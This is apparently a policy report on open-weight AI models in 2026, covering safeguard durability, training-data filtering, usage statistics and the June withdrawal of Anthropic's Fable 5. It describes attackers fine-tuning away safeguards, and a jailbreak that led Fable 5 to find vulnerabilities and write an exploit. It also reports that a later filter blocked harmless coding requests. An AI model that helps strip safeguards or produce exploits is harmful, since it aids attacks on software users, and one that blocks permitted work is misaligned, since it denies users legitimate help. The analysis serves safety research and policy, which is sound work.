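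Several research groups have tried to make these safeguards last. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six such defences on four open-weight models. In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The defences could delay the damage, but in most cases did not stop a persistent attacker. Earlier tests gave attackers a fixed budget, which made the defences look more durable than they were, because someone who holds the weights can keep going.

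Some proposals would change how developers build or distribute the model. One is to keep selected abilities in separate modules during pre-training and leave those modules out of the public release, though researchers have shown this only at small scale. Another is to encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with authorisation, but nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model. Encryption would also give a company control over access again, which many users choose open weights to avoid.

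### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats from the training data. They used harmless expert-level questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

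Their filter worked in two stages. A quick search flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words and cleared the rest, more than 90% of the text. A small language model then screened the flagged documents to determine which to discard. This second stage used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main training phase.

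The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the biology test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models resisted relearning the missing subject through up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on it. In earlier work, safeguards added after training rarely survived more than a few dozen steps. Further training on unrelated text also did not restore the missing knowledge, which matters to companies that adapt models for legitimate uses.

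O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training for someone who already has the computers. They think good data may be the greater obstacle, because the attacker has to collect the expert knowledge that the developer left out. The research dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, though we can only guess how much harder.

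Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant passage. Adding a safeguard after training helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood the strongest combined attack. A person who already has the right document may gain little from the model, though a capable model could still help them understand and apply it.

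It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond biology and small models. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is about 400 times the size of the models in the experiment. Other researchers have had less success filtering out toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. Hacking is a difficult case for filtering because much of it uses ordinary programming skills for hostile purposes.

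Open-weight developers may struggle to recover the cost of better methods from a free product. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. The standards would need to measure safety after modification, or the government could pay for guardrails that users soon remove.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

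Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during development and traced the rise to two sources. One was security-related text in the data for mid-training, a stage after the main pre-training. The other was security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks.

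The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the finished program, and had three attempts to take control of the program. A version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the previous model, K3, solved 33.3% and that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

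Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth. The rest of the gain presumably came from better general programming and reasoning, which Moonshot could not remove without spoiling the product. The released model failed twice as often as the version without the removal, but it still succeeded on about four tasks in five. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, so a model with that success rate is still very useful.

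Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain. All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21: 19 for the unfiltered version, 17 for the released one, 18 for DeepSeek's model and 7 for K3. The test may therefore have had only 21 tasks. If so, the released version completed two fewer than the unfiltered one, a difference that could easily be chance. The scores would also fit a larger test if its number of tasks were a multiple of 21.

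Moonshot also removed the material late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained K3, so K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking. O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the first day of training, so their durability results don't carry over to K3.1 Pro. Nor does Moonshot's modest result show that early filtering would fail.

Moonshot said it aimed to keep an open release from extending the frontier of hacking ability, which is a more limited goal than making the model harmless. It also said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, so the release added less risk than it otherwise would have. If the test had only 21 tasks, though, that ranking depends on a single task.

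Independent testing suggests that the released model retains a great deal of skill. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Mythos 5, one of the two models covered by the June order to Anthropic, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than before. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 completed AISI's hardest network.

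Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the original comparison, because the company kept both the test and the unfiltered version private. The two scores also don't show how much hacking ability further training would restore, or whether filtering made the model worse at helping defenders find and repair flaws. They cover only one kind of hacking task and don't cover biology, where filtering may work better. Moonshot still did more than most developers by publishing a comparison of the model with and without filtering, and Maier suggests asking other developers to do the same.

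### Hosting providers and makers of derivative models

A hosting provider that runs an open-weight model as a service sits between the model and its users, so it can do nearly everything a closed developer can: verify customers, filter requests, watch for misuse, report incidents and stop serving a faulty model. A download platform such as Hugging Face can check who downloads the files and remove dangerous versions, but it can't see how people use the model. A cloud company that rents out bare machines knows who is paying, but usually doesn't read what customers run on them.

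Developers could put some of these duties in their licences. Moonshot released K3's weights under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A licence could in principle require hosting providers to keep filters on or install corrections. This would work best with large companies that have contracts and reputations to protect. Tse and colleagues warn that use restrictions often disappear when people upload derivative models.

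Makers of derivative models can test what their own training changed, including whether it accidentally weakened the original safeguards. They can also name the model they started from and apply its developer's fixes. People who remove safeguards on purpose will ignore these duties, so platforms and hosting providers will have to find and refuse their models.

One objection to placing duties on hosting providers is that people with bad intentions will run the model themselves. Forkast notes that anyone can copy K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights and run them on machines with no outside connection, where no central party can monitor their use. The duties would then mainly affect honest customers, some of whom chose an open model so that nobody would read their requests.

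Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because these models need expensive hardware. An Nvidia H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory. K3's weights alone would fill about ten of them, and the model needs more memory to run. A suitable system probably costs several hundred thousand dollars.

This barrier is useful but incomplete. Governments and rich criminal groups can buy the machines, and others can rent them by the hour, perhaps under a false name or in a country with no such duties. Checking who rents large clusters of chips would catch some of these renters. But if smaller models keep improving, models that run on a personal computer will eventually do what K3.1 Pro does now.

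## How open-weight models spread and who uses them

Many people use open-weight models without ever visiting the developer's page. They download a compressed copy from a volunteer, pay a hosting provider, or buy a product whose maker may not say which model is inside. Each route shows up in different statistics, so downloads, derivative counts and token shares can give different rankings of which models are popular. If someone stopped using a restricted closed model, that change would also appear in only some of these figures.

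### From a set of files to a product

Alibaba releases its Qwen models in many sizes. In August 2026, it released both the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. The smaller model got more than 13,000 likes on Hugging Face in its first month, the fastest rise in the platform's history, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026).

Even this model is too big for most home computers as published. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 54 gigabytes, more than an ordinary graphics card can hold. Quantisation shrinks the files by storing each weight less precisely. With four bits per weight, each weight can take only 16 values, and the whole model fits in about 14 gigabytes. The rounding reduces accuracy, usually only slightly at four bits but more with fewer bits.

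A model's design can also make it easier to run. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token (hence "A3B"). The computer still has to hold all 35 billion in memory, but it does less than a tenth of the arithmetic it would do if the model used them all, so a laptop with enough memory can produce text at a usable speed.

Volunteers and small companies outside Alibaba do most of this compression, often publishing compressed copies within days of a release. Unsloth, which specialises in these copies, is the third-largest source of derivative models on Hugging Face, according to a summer report by the platform, quoted by Constellation Research. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) attributes 16.4% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025 to an account run by the community around LM Studio, a program for running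 models on personal computers, and 4.6% to Alibaba's own Qwen account. These figures suggest that a count based on developers' own pages misses a lot of use.

Many users then train the model further. Changing all 27 billion weights takes several expensive chips, but a common shortcut called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps those weights fixed and trains a small addition. If a layer contains a grid W of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where B is 5,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 5,000. W has 25 million numbers, while B and A together have 160,000, or about 0.6% as many. One person with a rented chip can often train such an addition in a few hours and share it as a small file.

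The licence matters most when someone wants to pass on or sell the result. Most Qwen weights are under Apache 2.0, and 71.5% of the thousand most-downloaded models on Hugging Face have a permissive licence, according to the software company MoClaw. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in September under its own licence, and Liquid AI, an American developer, restricts use by companies that make $10 million a year or more. Such terms hardly affect hobbyists, but a large company's lawyers have to read them, and a hosting provider may need a separate agreement.

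For the largest models, hardware costs push most users towards hosting providers. If a suitable machine cost $40 an hour and could produce 20 million tokens an hour (invented numbers), a provider with enough customers to keep it busy would pay $2 per million tokens. A company using its own machine at 5% of capacity would pay $40 per million, so it would need a strong reason, such as secret data, to run the model itself. The number of providers on the routing service OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 in the year to November 2026.

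The last step is building the model into a product. A software company that rents a hosted Qwen model can often replace it by changing a few settings and repeating its tests. If the company has fine-tuned Qwen on its own documents, it also has to repeat the training, so switching to another model family is probably harder for users of derivative models than for those who rent access.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which low prices and open release spread Chinese models, and wide adoption drives further improvement. The loop is weaker than it would be for a hosted service, because the Chinese developer Alibaba can't see what people do with downloaded copies. It can still learn from the derivative models and tools they publish.

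### Downloads and derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023 to March 2026. Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and reached 1.15 billion cumulative downloads by March 2026, against 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Qwen alone had 942 million, about twice as many as Meta's Llama.

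A "download" in these figures is any request for a model's files, including automatic requests by software. Some programs fetch a model every time their developers test a change. Longpre and colleagues found that tests of vLLM, a popular program for running models, kept downloading Meta's tiny OPT-125M although hardly anyone used the model. They therefore counted each user at most once a day per model and, for their main results, ignored downloads of models more than a year old. Ignoring older models removes a lot of automatic traffic, but it also removes downloads by people who are happy with an old model.

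Downloads can understate use as well. A hosting provider may download a model once and serve it to a million people. Companies also keep internal copies, and people in China may use other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, processed 27% of the tokens that went through OpenRouter's leading open models by January, but it had a much smaller share of downloads.

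Small models account for most downloads because they are cheap to run and test. In Lambert and Brand's data, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three quarters of downloads. In one month, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all the models of OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Small models have an even larger share when all kinds of models on Hugging Face are counted, including ones that only sort or search text. Where the size is known, models under 1 billion parameters have received 83% of downloads and models above 100 billion just 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). Qwen's lead in downloads is therefore weak evidence about competition with a model like Fable 5, since users could not replace such a model with a 600-million-parameter Qwen.

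Companies' own download figures can be much higher than outside counts. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that its open models had passed 3 billion downloads in six months, while Hugging Face counted 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta for the year so far. Lambert and Brand counted 154 million Qwen downloads in February, or about 920 million over six months at that rate. Growth since February could explain some of the difference, and Alibaba may also have included other platforms and other kinds of models.

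The same discrepancy appears in counts of derivative models. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, when Hugging Face counted 151,448. Hugging Face's count was growing by 180 to 210 a day, which is consistent with its figure of more than 170,000 in the autumn. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. They excluded simple repackaging and models with five or fewer downloads.

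Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so it is better evidence that someone used the model. But many derivatives are experiments that nobody else uses. Across all models on Hugging Face, 85.6% have had fewer than 200 downloads. Companies also keep many of their best derivatives private, and a public derivative isn't counted if its maker doesn't name the original model.

### Tokens and spending on OpenRouter

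Token counts measure actual use more closely. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models processed 31% of tokens in the first week of that period and 78% in the week of 23 November. 凤凰网科技's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) reports that seven of the ten most-used open-weight developers are Chinese and together account for 83% of open-weight tokens.

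Closed models still take nearly three quarters of what customers spend on OpenRouter. If they handle 22% of the tokens, a token processed by a closed model brings in roughly ten times as much, on average, as one processed by an open model. In late November, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of spending on programming, the largest category, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*, a Chinese state media report (陈, 2026).

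Token counts are also a poor measure of work. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps, sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at each step. The average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, against 3,500 for a request from a person, and 99% of the agents' tokens were input. Agents' share of all tokens rose from 19% to 79% during the year. A cheap model that processes the same file a hundred times can therefore use more tokens than an expensive one that does more useful work. Free promotions also distort the count. Dataconomy describes how promotions in developer tools raised token counts for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, early in 2026.

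OpenRouter's customers are probably more sensitive to price than most, since the service makes it easy to compare models and switch between them. A bank that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through a large cloud company, and that use doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data. Longpre and colleagues rejected OpenRouter as a measure of use partly because it favours models that have no service elsewhere. The data also leave out consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). They therefore undercount both closed models bought directly and open models run privately, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

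Company surveys could count private use, but they can miss some of it because a manager who buys a product may not know that it runs on Qwen.

### Checking the 61% figure

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models had a share of under 2% on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61% "among the top models" in 2026. Both figures have a source, but they measure different things.

*State of AI*, a 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (Aubakirova), found that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of tokens in late 2024 to a peak of nearly 30% in 2025. These are shares of all traffic on OpenRouter, although ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* presents the 30% as a share of worldwide use.

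The 61% seems to come from one week in early 2026. Aigazine, a minor site but the only one that gives the calculation, reports that Chinese models processed 5.3 trillion of about 8.7 trillion tokens that week. The 8.7 trillion covers only the platform's ten most-used models, both open and closed. Graylin and Rosenwasser's phrase "among the top models" is therefore accurate, but the rise from under 2% to 61% compares a share of all usage with a share of usage among ten models.

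The Chinese share of OpenRouter traffic can vary greatly with the choice of denominator. In the week ending 22 November 2026, the top nine models included six Chinese ones, which processed 111 trillion tokens, and three American ones, which processed 19 trillion. The six Chinese models therefore had 85% of the top nine's traffic and 53% of OpenRouter's total of 210 trillion tokens, a majority by either measure. The full Chinese share of the total was above 53%, since some of the remaining 80 trillion tokens must have gone to Chinese models outside the top nine.

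The table gives the Chinese share by several measures. Some of the percentages are simple calculations from the published totals.

| What the measure counts | Period | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 tracked language models (Lambert and Brand) | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% |
| Downloads of all models on Hugging Face (Hugging Face (2026)) | Year to March 2026 | 41% |
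| Downloads of models under a year old, once per user per day (Longpre and colleagues) | Year to August 2025 | 17% |
| New derivative models, by country of the original (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% |
| OpenRouter tokens, ten most-used open models (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 73% |
| OpenRouter tokens, ten most-used models of any kind (Aigazine) | One week in early 2026 | 61% |
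| OpenRouter tokens, nine most-used models of any kind (Yicai Global) | Week to 22 November 2026 | 85% |
| All OpenRouter tokens, six leading Chinese models only (Yicai Global) | Week to 22 November 2026 | 53% |

The 17% figure is low partly because Longpre and colleagues credited each download to whoever uploaded the copy. Volunteers and online communities without a clear nationality made up more than half of that total, and many of their files were compressed versions of Chinese or American models.

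### What scientists use

Published research provides evidence of model use that doesn't rely on download counts or router data. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models. Software then separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned one, and removed statements about using AI to help write the paper. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

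Papers that used a single family of models best show researchers' preferences, because the researchers had to choose one. The share of these papers using open-weight families reached 44% in 2026, and half of those used Qwen. The share using OpenAI's GPT family fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Chinese models made up about 60% of the open-weight choices, or roughly 27% of all single-family papers.

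Much of the growth came from China. In 2026, after adjustment for other factors, 37% of papers involving Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model, against 9% of papers with no visible link to China. A 9% share is substantial for models that hardly featured three years earlier, but it is far from the dominance the OpenRouter figures suggest. Scientists aren't typical customers. Papers also appear months after the work, so Dunivin's data can't yet show the effects of events in the summer of 2026.

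### What customers get for the lower price

Estimates of the price difference between open and closed models vary widely. In September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that the best open model trailed the closed leader by three points on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. It also put an open model two points behind Fable 5 at 30% of the price. Hugging Face's autumn report compares Fable 5, at $50 per million output tokens, with the open model GLM-5.2, at $4.40, or about 9% of the price. GLM-5.2 also beat Fable 5 on a narrow test of designing web pages in one attempt.

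List prices can mislead because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. The cost of a completed task is roughly:

cost per success = (price per token × tokens per attempt) ÷ success rate

Suppose a closed model charges $50 per million tokens, uses 20,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time. Each success costs $1.25 on average. An open model that charges $4.40 per million tokens, uses 50,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time costs about $0.37 per success. The closed model costs about 11 times as much per token but only about 3.4 times as much per success.

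Failures also take up people's time. If each failed attempt takes $5 of an employee's time, the cost per success rises to $2.50 for the closed model and $3.70 for the open one. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a company might sensibly pay for a closed model for difficult work and use an open one for routine work. OpenRouter's split between tokens and spending fits that pattern.

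Cheaper open models have helped lower what people pay. The average price of a million paid tokens on OpenRouter fell by 84% between early January and late November, from $0.88 to $0.14. OpenRouter attributes 28% of the fall to customers who moved to cheaper open-weight models and 33% to the reuse of stored input, which costs much less than processing it again. Total spending on the platform grew more than eightfold, even as customers switched some work to open models.

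### National and city projects

Some governments use open weights to get a model of their own without paying to train one from scratch. Graylin and Rosenwasser name three projects built on Qwen: Singapore's national model, K2 Think from the United Arab Emirates, and a model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published in June 2026.

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, makes models for Southeast Asian languages, which large developers' models often handle badly. It built earlier versions on American open-weight models, but in 2025 it released one built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. That year a university in Abu Dhabi also used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make K2 Think, training it further in step-by-step reasoning. Projects of this size cost a small fraction of what a frontier model costs.

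Holding the weights protects a government from suddenly losing access, but not from the original model's faults, including any political slant that the government's own training doesn't remove. The government also depends on Alibaba for the next generation of models. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed doesn't affect projects like these much, because they use mid-sized models, which Alibaba still publishes. It would matter a great deal to a government that wanted to build on Alibaba's best model.

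A developer that builds on Qwen can later switch to another model. The Abu Dhabi university behind K2 Think built the first version on Qwen but based the second on a model it had trained itself. In September 2026 it published K2-Horizon, with 375 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence. According to Mozilla, a Swiss public consortium went further by training a national model on public supercomputers and releasing the training data and code as well as the weights.

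Such projects may bring more prestige than use. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, listed K2-Horizon with 1,200 downloads soon after its release, while GLM-5.3, published the same day, had 410,100. Download counts exclude people who use a national model through a government service, but a gap that large suggests few outside developers had adopted K2-Horizon. The number of countries with a model built on Qwen is therefore weak evidence of how many people in those countries rely on Chinese AI.

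### American open-weight developers

Meta once supplied most of the American open-weight models in use. In January 2025, its Llama models accounted for 37% of the tokens processed by the leading open models on OpenRouter. By August, after the disappointing release of Llama 4, they were no longer among those leading models. Older Llama models still get many downloads, and about a tenth of new derivatives build on them.

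Nvidia has taken over part of Meta's role. In 2026 it published Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 561 billion parameters and was one of the nine most used models on OpenRouter in November. Nvidia optimises many of its models for its own chips, so releasing them also promotes its hardware. AMD, a competing chipmaker, has published more than 200 models this year, though its largest are conversions of other developers' models.

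OpenAI released two open-weight models, called GPT-OSS, in August 2025, and Google publishes the Gemma family of small and mid-sized models. Among newer companies, Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling, which has 952 billion parameters, and Arcee AI published Trinity-Large. The nonprofit Ai2 and IBM release smaller models.

Individual American models can be very popular. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. The larger GPT-OSS model had about 20 times as many downloads as its benchmark after six months, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 11 times as many after two months. DeepSeek V3.2 had fewer downloads than its benchmark. The comparison slightly overstates the larger GPT-OSS model's popularity because few popular models are of its size, but the smaller version is also the most-downloaded model in a much more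 crowded size class.

In an essay that PodRocket reposted, Lambert argues that an American model will be widely adopted if it performs well for its size and has a truly permissive licence, citing GPT-OSS, Nemotron 3 and Gemma 4 as examples. If that is right, many developers choose Qwen because it is good and easy to use, and would use an American model that was equally so. Proposals to increase the supply of American models would then have a better chance of winning users.

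American developers still release few large open models of their own. In the first seven months of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters. In five of those months, no original American open model reached 130 billion. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese models, some only compressed or converted for particular chips, according to 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's figures. Counting the large models uploaded by American companies would therefore greatly overstate how independent the American supply is.

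American developers are gaining in absolute terms, but there is little sign that they are gaining share. From August 2025 to March 2026, Nvidia, Ai2, IBM and the other smaller American developers had about 56 million downloads combined, or 6% of Qwen's cumulative total. GPT-OSS appeared in 0.7% of scientific papers that used a single model family in the first half of 2026, and Llama's share fell from 12% to 8.6%. Nemotron's place in OpenRouter's top nine is the best evidence of a recovery, since customers there can easily choose a Chinese model instead. But seven Chinese companies account for 83% of open-weight tokens, which leaves 17% for all other open-weight developers, American and European.

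## What happened when Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026

For 19 days in June 2026, no customer could use Anthropic's most capable public model, and Z.ai launched a strong open-weight model in the same week. This is the closest thing yet to a test of whether users switch to Chinese open models when an American closed model becomes unavailable. Z.ai's traffic rose sharply, but there is little sign that many customers left Anthropic, and the data can't fully separate the effect of the ban from the effect of Z.ai's launch.

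### The 19 days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. In response to these prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them.

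After officials learned of this, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed on sale, according to the company statement that Willison (2026) quotes. These included Opus 4.8, the strongest Claude model still available.

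Anthropic then tried the Amazon tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result. But if it is correct, the jailbreak added almost no risk, and the order removed an American model while a Chinese model that could do the same work stayed available.

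On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. It lifted its export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide from 1 July. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

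Fable 5 was less convenient to use after it returned. A new filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before and passed them to Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July, after which they needed usage credits.

OpenAI faced a milder restriction in the same weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. There were about 20 of these organisations, according to Forkast. OpenAI complied, though Sam Altman objected to the government "picking winners and losers", and launched the model more widely in July. The staged release did not take away any model that people already used. But most former Fable 5 users could not switch to OpenAI's newest model in late June, which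 should have made the Chinese alternatives more attractive.

### GLM-5.2

Z.ai was already testing GLM-5.2 with subscribers before the order, and opened it fully on 13 June. Xinzhiyuan's *Fable 5突遭下架，GLM-5.2全量开放* (2026) reports that a trial for users of the GLM Coding Plan, the company's subscription for programmers, had started about two days before the full opening. Eastmoney's *Anthropic最强模型被禁 智谱宣布新模型全量开放* (2026) adds that Z.ai promised the API and the weights for the following week.

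Sources conflict on when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. Cailian Press' *Anthropic模型下线引爆AI替代潮，智谱盘中一度涨超13%* (2026) reports that Z.ai open-sourced the model on 15 June, but it also cites a broker who was still expecting the weights. Chang's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model*, written the same day, says they would come later that week. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) is dated 16 June, while GMT8 Press' *Global large model "New Three Musketeers" pattern* (2026) gives 17 June. These last two dates can both be right, because the evening of 16 June in America is already 17 June in Beijing. For about four days after the shutdown, therefore, GLM-5.2 was a hosted Chinese service whose weights had been promised but not released, and customers who wanted a model that nobody could withdraw had to wait.

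The MIT licence let anyone host the model once the weights were released, and Willison found nine providers offering it on OpenRouter almost at once. Z.ai emphasised the contrast with Anthropic, announcing that frontier intelligence should not belong to only a few people or be subject to withdrawal at any moment. Its founder, Tang Jie, called the American restrictions "deeply regrettable". The company had done something similar in June 2024, when OpenAI stopped serving China and Z.ai offered the affected customers a special plan for switching.

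The model was also good. The table gives coding scores from the model card, Hugging Face's *GLM 5.2 FP8*.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.1 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 74.4 | 30.5 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 13.0 | 1.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 62.1 | 58.4 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 18 | 58 | 70 |

Outside companies ran the tests in the first two rows, according to the notes in FriendliAI's *GLM 5.2*. The FrontierSWE figure is a "dominance" score as of 16 June, which suggests that it ranks models against each other, so GLM-5.2's 74.4 probably doesn't mean it solved 74.4% of the tasks. Brokers and newspapers mostly quoted GLM-5.2's near-tie with Opus 4.8 on this test. On SWE-Marathon, Opus 4.8 scored twice as high as GLM-5.2, and The Context concludes that the gap widens as tasks get longer.

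Fable 5 scored 80.0 on SWE-bench Pro, about 11 points above Opus 4.8 and about 18 above GLM-5.2. Developers who lost Fable 5 could move to Opus 4.8 without changing suppliers. On this test at least, they had no quality reason to choose the Chinese model instead. Its much lower price was a reason to choose it, but would have been one even without the ban.

### Traffic on OpenRouter

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an analyst's post from 2 July, calculates each developer's share of prompt tokens from daily OpenRouter data. It concludes that Z.ai gained most of the share that Anthropic lost. The table adds up some of the post's figures to show the other Chinese developers as a group.

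| Week in June | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic | Z.ai | DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | All five Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before the launch | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 9–15, launch and shutdown | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 67.6% | 67.6% |
| 16–22, GLM-5.2 arrives | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 23–29, Fable 5 still off | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 59.1% | 65.8% |

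The last column doesn't fit the post's conclusion very well. Z.ai gained 6.7 points, but the five Chinese developers together had a slightly smaller share at the end of June than before Fable 5 came out. Shares don't show which customers switched to which developer, so Anthropic's customers may have gone to Z.ai while DeepSeek's went elsewhere. The simpler explanation is that GLM-5.2 mostly attracted people who were already using cheap Chinese models.

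The size of Anthropic's loss also depends on the starting point. Its share fell by 3.1 percentage points from the launch week, when many people were trying out Fable 5, but by 1.5 points from the week before. Over that longer period, its traffic grew from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion because the whole platform was growing. Swings of this size are common on OpenRouter. MiniMax gained 3.6 points and lost 4.0 within the same month, though none of its models had been banned.

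The zeros for Z.ai understate its total traffic, since its older model, GLM-5.1, was handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. The shares probably cover only the most-used models, because the eight developers in the post's table add up to 99.8% in the first week, which leaves almost nothing for Alibaba, Moonshot or xAI. With GLM-5.1 included, Z.ai's traffic still rose more than fivefold, from roughly 0.4 trillion tokens a week to 2.3 trillion.

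The post's daily figures come closest to separating the effect of Fable 5's withdrawal from that of GLM-5.2's release. On 13, 14 and 15 June, Fable 5 was gone and GLM-5.2 had not yet reached OpenRouter. If the ban alone had pushed people towards Z.ai, GLM-5.1's usage should have risen on those days. It handled 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens, all below its usual level. When GLM-5.2 arrived on 16 June, GLM-5.1 jumped to 231 billion, possibly because coding tools redirected requests to it. The two models together reached 600 billion the next day and had settled at about 330 billion a day by the last week of June.

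I don't think three days are strong evidence, since two of them fell on a weekend and few people would swap Fable 5 for an older, much weaker model. But the timing fits a successful launch better than users leaving Anthropic. Use of Chinese models was also rising long before the order. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, dates their growth on the platform from March. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that the four most-used models in the week of the shutdown, 8 to 14 June, were all Chinese.

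### What Fable 5's users did

Only one study seems to have followed the people who lost access and compared them with others. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line naming the model it used. Hua used these lines to identify 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days, and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

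Among the first group's pull requests with a Claude line, 82.3% named Fable 5 while it was available and 0.9% did during the suspension. Most of the work went to Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next model down, which 74.6% named during the suspension.

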